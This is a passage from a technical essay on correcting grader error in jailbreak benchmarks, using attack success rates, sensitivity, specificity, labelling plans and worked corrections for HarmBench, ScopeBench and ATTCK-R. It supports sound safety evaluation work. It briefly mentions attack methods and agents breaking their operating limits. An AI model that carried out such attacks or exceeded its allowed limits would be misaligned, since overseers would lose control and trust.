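Ghosh and colleagues defend a grader that flags too many responses as unsafe. Most systems they test have had safety training and usually respond safely, so they want the grader to catch the rare unsafe response. Each model in their group of graders has an adjustable confidence threshold, which trades off false flags against missed unsafe responses.

Flagging too much is sensible for a screening test, where a positive result leads to a more careful second test. But AILuminate's checklist records that people do not review every response the grader flags, so false positives count toward the score. The checklist also records that the grader reliably achieves a low false positive rate, while the main text of the same paper describes the rate as high.

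Chao and colleagues also call their grader conservative, but they mean that it may report too few successful attacks. The word can therefore be used to excuse either overstating or understating harm. This explanation is explicit but weak, because knowing which way a grader errs is a reason to correct its results.

MLCommons also says it keeps the AILuminate grader confidential to prevent developers from using it as a filter. This secrecy stops outsiders from running the grader on their own labelled responses, but MLCommons could still publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and it has published error rates for its jailbreak benchmarks. A detailed breakdown would be riskier to publish, because it could show developers which kinds of harmful response the grader tends to miss.

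Confidentiality therefore explains why nobody else can measure the errors, but not why MLCommons grades on uncorrected scores. Ghosh and colleagues list better estimates of grader error among possible improvements for later versions, which suggests they see the lack of correction partly as unfinished work.

### What the software calculates

Evaluation software makes the raw rate the easiest number to report. According to Miller, two widely used packages could calculate the standard error of the mean in 2024. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, had a built-in function for it, and OpenAI Evals estimated it by bootstrapping. Both calculations need only a list of scores, but correcting for grader error also requires a labelled set.

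No benchmark team cites its software as the reason, so this explanation is also an inference. Software could plausibly explain why teams habitually leave the correction out, but the technical obstacle is small, since Lee and colleagues have released code that does the calculation.

Garak comes closer to making correction routine, because it ships with a file of quality measures for its graders, called detectors. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the file includes each evaluated detector's sensitivity ("hit recall") and specificity ("pass recall"). The labels behind these figures come partly from people and partly from language models. The page presents the measures as a way to rank detectors and gives no formula for correcting an attack rate with them.

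The ranking uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and calls any detector above 0.8 "Excellent". F1 leaves out the harmless responses that a detector correctly passes, so a detector can score well despite a high false positive rate. The page's sample entry has an F1 of 0.85, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. A detector with those error rates would report an ASR of 30% when the true rate was about 8%. The file can include confidence intervals for F1, but the format shown has none for sensitivity or specificity, which are needed to propagate the detector's uncertainty into the ASR's confidence interval.

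### Who gains from an uncorrected rate?

A paper benefits from high attack rates if it presents an attack and from low ones if it presents a defence, so researchers may skip the correction because it would hurt their results. The published support for this explanation is indirect. Miller complains of a "highest number is best" mentality in language-model evaluation, and Lee and colleagues warn that some reported improvements may come from grader bias instead of real gains.

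Self-interest doesn't explain the omission very well, because correction would improve some researchers' results. With JailbreakBench's error rates, correction raises any raw attack success rate above about 68% and lowers any rate below it. The strongest attacks would look slightly stronger, and a defence with a raw rate of 20% would drop to about 10%. If self-interest were the main cause, researchers reporting strong attacks or good defences would be eager to correct. Lee and colleagues describe uncorrected reporting as common practice, which suggests habit more than self-interest.

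Researchers who want a favorable result can influence it more by choosing the grader than by leaving out a correction for its errors. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, switching from phrase matching to a language model with a scoring guide cut the translation attack's success rate by 93 percentage points. Correcting for the errors of a reasonably good grader would not change a result that much.

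### What the advice on error bars covers

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the main statistical advice for these evaluations, doesn't discuss grader error. Its five recommendations concern standard errors, groups of related questions, repeated sampling, paired comparisons between models, and sample size.

The paper writes the score on question *i* as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts and εᵢ is random variation around that average. The interval is meant to cover the average of xᵢ. If a grader's verdicts vary from one run to the next, the variation adds to εᵢ and widens the interval, as it should. But if the grader always mistakes a certain kind of evasive answer for help, the mistake becomes part of xᵢ. The interval then surrounds the wrong average.

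Following the advice can even make a biased result look more certain. Miller recommends collecting several answers to each question. In one example, using four answers instead of one halves the variance, which makes the confidence interval about 30% narrower but leaves any grader bias unchanged.

This matters little for Miller's example benchmarks, such as MATH, HumanEval and RACE-H, because an answer key or software tests decide whether each answer is right. Lee and colleagues object that the same framework assumes true labels, which a language-model grader can't guarantee. Miller does take bias seriously elsewhere. The paper advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can change the average score. In one example the score rises from 67% to 75%, and grader error can easily cause a bias of that size.

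Advice for safety testing has the same gap. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) criticises jailbreak studies for using too few prompts and recommends a binomial interval. For 75 successes on 150 prompts, the 95% interval is about 42% to 58%. Like the Wilson interval, the binomial interval it recommends treats every grader label as correct.

Government guidance has been slow to address grader error. In February 2026, NIST proposed more detailed statistical models of benchmark uncertainty, but demonstrated them on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which all have answer keys. In its report on ARIA, a pilot programme that included red teaming, NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" as work still under way.

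The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The guidance tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. Correction is optional: evaluators "may also consider" techniques such as prediction-powered inference. The guidance also recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, but doesn't say that these should include grader error.

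Even this advice doesn't formally apply to jailbreak benchmarks. The Network excludes red teaming, refusal testing and the interpretation of results from the document's scope, but says it may cover such areas in future publications.

Researchers have gone further than the official guidance. Dubois and colleagues estimate a grader's biases in the same statistical model they use to answer the evaluation's main question. Erez and colleagues propose building reliability estimates into attack-testing software so users can correct its results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends checking and reporting Youden's J, with a confidence interval, before trusting any corrected rate.

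### The case for the raw rate

One good reason to keep the raw rate as the main result is that it is reproducible. Anyone who runs the same grader on the same responses, with settings that make its verdicts repeatable, gets the same number. Ghosh and colleagues made repeatability one of their two priorities when they chose how to combine their graders' verdicts.

The raw rate also requires no assumptions about the grader's error rates, and those assumptions can matter more than the correction itself. For the HarmBench classifier, a raw ASR of 30% could drop to 17% or stay at about 30%, depending on how the analyst weights the labelled responses. If a benchmark published only the 17%, its main result would depend on a weighting that many readers might reject.

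Finally, a raw rate can be corrected later, when someone has better estimates of the grader's error rates. Recovering the raw rate from a corrected one is harder and sometimes impossible. On ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues set negative corrected rates to zero, so a corrected rate of 0% could come from any raw rate up to 9.5%. They avoid the problem by reporting the uncorrected result first.

However, the raw rate is free of assumptions only as a description of the grader's verdicts. Anyone who reads it as the share of harmful responses assumes that the grader's errors cancel out or don't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASR comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack works better.

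Later correction is possible only if the developers publish the error counts beside the rate. Readers can reconstruct the counts from JailbreakBench's table, which is enough for a first attempt. HarmBench's agreement figure is not enough because it doesn't separate false positives from misses. Gao separated them two years later with a rerun, which was possible because the classifier and the labelled responses were public. If a grader is confidential, or runs on a commercial model since withdrawn, outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and any counts the developers didn't publish may be lost permanently.

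## What would a benchmark have to collect and publish?

To correct a benchmark's rates, readers need human labels from its own runs and a record of how the team chose the responses to label. The labels need to include responses that the grader passed as harmless. A few counts per system are then enough to calculate the corrected rate, its interval and the grader's error rates.

### Which responses to label

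For each system and type of attack, the team can split the responses by the grader's verdict and label a random sample from each side. Suppose a grader flags 500 of 2,000 responses from system A. People label 200 of the flagged responses and judge 130 harmful (65%), then label 200 of the other 1,500 and judge 4 harmful (2%). The run contains about 325 + 30 = 355 harmful responses, or 17.8%, compared with the grader's raw rate of 25%.

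The team also has to publish the sampling probabilities, here 40% for flagged responses and 13% for the rest, so that readers can scale the counts up to the whole run. A reader who treated the 400 labels as a plain random sample would get a false positive rate of 26%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would then turn the raw rate of 25% into −2%.

Labelling only the flagged responses takes less work, but it leaves out the successes that the grader missed. In the GCG experiment by Wan and colleagues, a team that read only the 33 responses flagged by the HarmBench classifier would have confirmed 27 of the 48 successes. The other 21 were among the 1,007 responses that the classifier did not flag. A random sample of 100 of those responses would probably have contained only about two of the missed successes, and two in 100 is compatible with anything from 6 to 71 misses in total.

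Running more graders can make the misses easier to find. Wan and colleagues ran eight on the same responses. All eight passed 918 responses and all eight flagged 10. They split on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. Llama Guard 3 missed only three successes, so the 918 contain at most three. Reading the 122 responses that at least one grader flagged, about an eighth of the total, would therefore have found at least 45 of the 48. A team would still need to sample the 918, because it couldn't know in advance that they contained so few successes.

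Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict, since they may defer to it and make the grader look more accurate than it is. For ScopeBench, which tests whether security agents stay within their limits, Caldwell and colleagues hid both the verdict and the model's name from their expert.

### How many labels, and of which kind?

The variance formula can be turned around to give the number of labels needed for a chosen margin. Take the HarmBench classifier at a raw rate of 30%, which its measured error rates correct to 17.2%. Nearly all the uncertainty from labelling comes from the specificity, and holding that part of the 95% interval to ±2 points takes

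1.96² × (1 − c)² × sp(1 − sp) / (J² × 0.02²) ≈ 1,330 harmless responses,

where c is the corrected rate and sp the specificity. The 326 harmless responses in the HarmBench set give about ±4 points.

The sensitivity needs some labels too. Lee and colleagues derived a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two classes. They wrote it for graders that mark answers correct or incorrect. With "harmful" in place of "correct", it becomes

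harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/raw rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate).

The rule allocates more labels to harmless responses when the grader flags few responses or makes more false positives than misses. For the HarmBench classifier at a raw rate of 30%, the two factors are 2.33 and 2.48, which multiply to about 5.8, so the team should label about 5.8 harmless responses for each harmful one. A team that doesn't yet know the grader's error rates can start with a pilot of about ten labels in each class.

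The exact optimum in this case is about 11 to 1. The rule gives a different ratio because it assumes a very accurate grader, for which the raw rate is close to the true rate. Here the raw rate is 30% and the corrected rate is 17%. Using the corrected rate in the rule's first factor gives about 12 to 1. The exact optimum needs only 3% fewer labels than the rule, so the difference hardly matters.

A bigger practical difficulty is that nobody knows whether a response is harmless until someone has labelled it. A team therefore has to choose which responses to label using only what it can already see, such as the grader's verdict. The next table compares how many labels different plans would need for a margin of ±2 points in this example, assuming the grader has scored enough responses that the raw rate is known almost exactly.

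| How the team collects and uses its labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Separate set, half harmful and half harmless, with Rogan-Gladen | 2,680 |
| Separate set divided by Lee and colleagues' rule, with Rogan-Gladen | 1,630 |
| Separate set with the best possible division, with Rogan-Gladen | 1,580 |
| Random sample of the run, without the grader | 1,370 |
| Random sample of the run, combined with the grader's verdicts | 750 |
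| Sample of the run split by verdict, about 290 flagged and 110 not | 400 |

For a single system, a separate labelled set needs more human labels than ignoring the grader, and about four times as many as a sample split by verdict. It needs the fewest labels overall only when more than about four systems share it and the grader's error rates are the same on all of them, which they often aren't.

The figure of 400 labels is a little low. Only about 0.6% of the responses the classifier passes would be harmful, so a sample of 110 would probably contain one miss or none, and the usual formulas are unreliable with counts that small. Labelling 300 passed responses and 300 flagged ones gives a margin of error of about ±1.8 points and a more reliable check on the misses.

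The number of labels worth collecting depends on the size of the run. With 400 graded responses, sampling error alone contributes about ±5.5 points to the corrected rate. Raising the number of harmless labels from 326 to 1,330 would narrow the whole interval only from ±6.8 points to ±5.9. People could instead read all 400 responses, which would remove the need for a correction.

Souly and colleagues got 1,361 labelled responses for StrongREJECT with a budget of $2,500, or under $2 each. At that price, 600 labels for each of ten systems would cost about $11,000, though specialists who can judge whether a synthesis route works would charge far more. Correcting the rate for each of ten attacks on every system would cost ten times as much. A cheaper option is to spread each system's labels over all the attacks, keep the sampling probabilities, and correct only the system's average. The benchmark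 should then mark the rates for single attacks as uncorrected.

### Errors in the human labels

The team has to decide what counts as harm before anyone labels a response. Nguyen and colleagues list four possible meanings of success: a policy violation, a response that isn't a refusal, useful assistance towards the prohibited goal, and demonstrated completion of the task. They add that one definition may not suit every request. Help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and specific enough to use before it counts as harmful, whereas a harassing message is harmful as soon as the model writes it.

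The cutoff for counting an attack as successful can change the result as much as a change of grader. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more from their GPT-4o grader as successes, the attack success rate was 4.6%. When they counted only the top score of 5, it was 1.3%. Human labels also depend on the definition of success, and if labellers record only "harmful" or "harmless", nobody can later apply a stricter or looser one. Recording separately whether the model complied and whether the content was usable would let readers calculate the grader's error rates under either definition.

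People disagree even when they have a written definition. To calibrate the ScopeBench grader, Caldwell and colleagues used 100 runs in which five people had each marked the actions that broke the limits. All five agreed on whether the run as a whole broke them in only 68 cases, and the grader matched them in 67 of those. Measured against the majority label on all 100 runs, however, the grader's specificity was only 65%. It cleared 10 of the 11 runs that all five people considered clean, but only 7 of the 15 that the majority considered clean and one or two people did not.

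A specificity of 65% would have made the correction unusable. It implies a false positive rate of about 35%, and the grader flagged a smaller share of runs than that for six of the eight models, so their corrected rates would have been negative. Caldwell and colleagues used a specificity of 90.5%, which came from one expert's labels on a fresh sample of the benchmark's own runs. The two samples differ in how many disputed runs they contain and in who labelled them. Because only one person labelled the fresh sample, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase in specificity came from the change of labeller.

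Plain mistakes by labellers also distort the measured error rates, mostly for the rarer class. For example, a perfect grader might be tested on 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, with labellers who get 5% of each class wrong. The labellers would mark 95 harmful and 45 harmless responses as harmful. The grader would flag only the 95 harmful ones among those 140, so its measured sensitivity would be 68% instead of 100%. Its measured specificity would be 99.4%.

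Correcting another system's results with those numbers can introduce a large error. If that system's true rate is 50%, the perfect grader reports 50%, and the correction changes it to 73%. If three labellers made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong on only 0.7% of responses, and the measured sensitivity would rise to 94%.

Labellers' mistakes are not always independent of graders' mistakes, though. Gao took harmful responses, added harmless text such as an opening refusal, and had two people relabel 80 of the altered responses that had fooled a grader. They disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the refusal had misled one of them, just as it misled the graders. When people and graders make the same mistakes, the grader's measured error rates are too low, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

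Latent-class models are the usual statistical remedy for imperfect labels. They treat the true class of each response as unknown and use the pattern of agreement among several raters, one of which can be the grader, to estimate how common harm is and how often each rater errs. Two raters are too few because the model then has five unknowns (the true rate of harm and two error rates per rater), while a two-by-two table of their labels has only three independent frequencies. Three raters give seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, so the model can be solved if the raters are better than chance.

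Such a model can correct for independent mistakes, and may be better than a majority vote when some raters are more careful than others. In its basic form, it assumes that raters err independently once the true class is fixed. With only three raters, fitting the model leaves no information to test that assumption. If all three mistake the same harmless list for harmful help, their agreement counts as evidence of harm in the model. The model also can't resolve disagreements about what counts as harm. If two raters count any compliance as harm and the third requires usable content, the model will probably classify the third as a rater who misses harmful responses.

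Benchmarks should publish every labeller's verdict on each response, or at least how often they disagreed. Readers can then recalculate the grader's error rates without the disputed responses and see how much the corrected rate changes.

### What two published corrections show

ScopeBench is close to the design described above. Its corrected rates have intervals that include the uncertainty in the labels. For Claude Opus 4.8, the interval for the share of runs that stayed within the limits is 57.2% to 81.7% before correction and 63.2% to 90.8% after.

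The weak point is the small number of labels. Caldwell and colleagues estimated 100% sensitivity because they found no violations in 50 unflagged runs, but that result is compatible with a miss in up to 7% of such runs. At that rate, the grader would have missed about 63 violations across all 882 unflagged runs, its sensitivity would be about 79%, and Opus's corrected share of runs within the limits would be about 74% instead of 77%. A bootstrap that only redraws those 50 labels can't capture this uncertainty, because it produces zero misses every time. The 100 labels also cover eight models, or about 12 runs each, which is far too few to check whether the grader's error rates are similar across models.

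Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, correct the result of a jailbreak method that works over several turns of conversation. Their grader reported an average ASR of 70.6%. An appendix gives these counts from 279 human-labelled samples:

| | Human label: violation | Human label: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: violation | 104 | 15 |
| Grader: no violation | 18 | 142 |

The false positive rate is 15/157, or 9.6%, and the miss rate is 18/122, or 14.8%. Rahman and colleagues round these up to 12% and 15%, and write the correction as

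(0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15) ≈ 0.70.

The left-hand side is 0.586/0.73, which is 0.80, or 0.81 with the unrounded error rates. Working forwards leads to the same conclusion. With the rounded error rates, a true rate of 70% would have produced a raw rate of about 63%, not 70.6%.

The appendix then gives a range of 0.68 to 0.73, which is meant to include the uncertainty in both error rates. The variance formula gives ±6.8 points, or about 74% to 87%, from the 279 labels alone, before accounting for the number of conversations. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from measuring sensitivity on 122 violations, because missed violations matter most when the true rate is high.

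Even 81% isn't a sound estimate of the true ASR, because the human labels record whether a sampled turn contained any violation, while the attack counts as successful when the grader finds a *severe* violation at some turn. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the grader wrongly reports a severe violation about 5% of the time, and conclude that about 95% of reported successes are genuine. But 5% is the chance at a single turn, and conversations average 4.5 turns. If errors are independent, the grader would wrongly count about 21% of conversations without a severe violation as successes. If it also caught every real success, the corrected rate would be about 63%. Correcting the published ASR properly would take labels on whole conversations, using the same definition of success as the ASR.

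Another argument in the appendix is that comparisons between attack methods are safe because the smallest gap, 3.4 points, is larger than an error margin of 2.5 points. That margin comes from the same range. If the grader's error rates are the same for both methods, the gap is real and the correction widens it to about 4.5 points. If the rates differ, the grader could create the whole gap by catching 4 or 5 more of every 100 successes for one method than for the other. The 279 labels can't rule that out unless they include enough from each method to compare the error rates.

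Rahman and colleagues call their bounds first-order estimates and warn that error rates may vary between models and types of harm. They also printed all four counts, so anyone can redo and correct the arithmetic. The 0.70 would have been much harder to check if they had published only the grader's F1 score and kappa, as many papers do.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers parts of this design, but not the counts. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices open for comment until the end of March. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising results beyond a benchmark's intended scope. An ordinary sampling interval would satisfy the advice on intervals.

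The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July guidance on that draft. Besides checking graders against people, the guidance recommends keeping full logs of what the grader did, recording the versions and settings behind each result, and tuning an evaluation on different data from that used for the final result. A jailbreak benchmark that followed all of this would have most of the material needed to correct for grader error. However, the guidance does not recommend publishing false positives and misses separately.

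Teaching material goes a little further. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab that treats red teaming as a form of measurement, includes a lecture topic on graders whose error rates differ between groups. It also teaches students to correct automated results with a small set of human labels.

### A model results table

The likelihood function that Shen and colleagues use needs only six counts: the four combinations of human and grader labels, and the numbers of positives and negatives among the responses that only the grader scored. All six fit in one row of a results table. The formula assumes that the human-labelled sample is random, so a team that uses the grader's verdicts to choose which responses to label has to report that.

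The table below continues the invented example. Two systems each answered 2,000 requests directly and another 2,000 under attack. People labelled 200 responses that the grader flagged, or all of them where there were fewer than 200, and 200 that it did not flag.

| System and condition | Flagged, of 2,000 | Raw rate (sampling interval) | Harmful among labelled flagged | Harmful among labelled unflagged | Corrected rate (propagated interval) |
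|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no attack | 60 | 3.0% (2.3–3.8%) | 18 of 60 | 0 of 200 | 0.9% (0.5–2.8%) |
| B, no attack | 20 | 1.0% (0.6–1.5%) | 10 of 20 | 0 of 200 | 0.5% (0.2–2.4%) |
| A, attack | 500 | 25.0% (23.2–26.9%) | 130 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 17.8% (15.5–20.8%) |
| B, attack | 500 | 25.0% (23.2–26.9%) | 90 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 12.0% (10.1–14.7%) |

The corrected rate counts the estimated harmful responses among both those the grader flagged and those it didn't. Its confidence interval combines the Wilson intervals for three shares: the share of responses flagged, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. Each Wilson interval is scaled by how much a change in that share changes the corrected rate.

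Without an attack, B looks clearly safer than A on the raw rates but not on the corrected ones. The upper ends of both intervals depend almost entirely on the 200 unflagged responses, so extra money would be best spent on labelling more unflagged responses. Under attack, the raw rates are identical, but the corrected rates show that B gave fewer harmful responses. The grader wrongly flagged about 16% of B's harmless responses and 11% of A's.

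The notes under such a table should say what counts as harmful, who labelled the responses and how often they disagreed, which version of the grader produced the verdicts, and whether the rate counts single answers or whole requests. Nguyen and colleagues also want benchmarks to state whether every request or every category has equal weight. The weights also affect the correction. If each category counts equally in the published average, the team should correct each category before averaging, or weight the labelled responses the same way.
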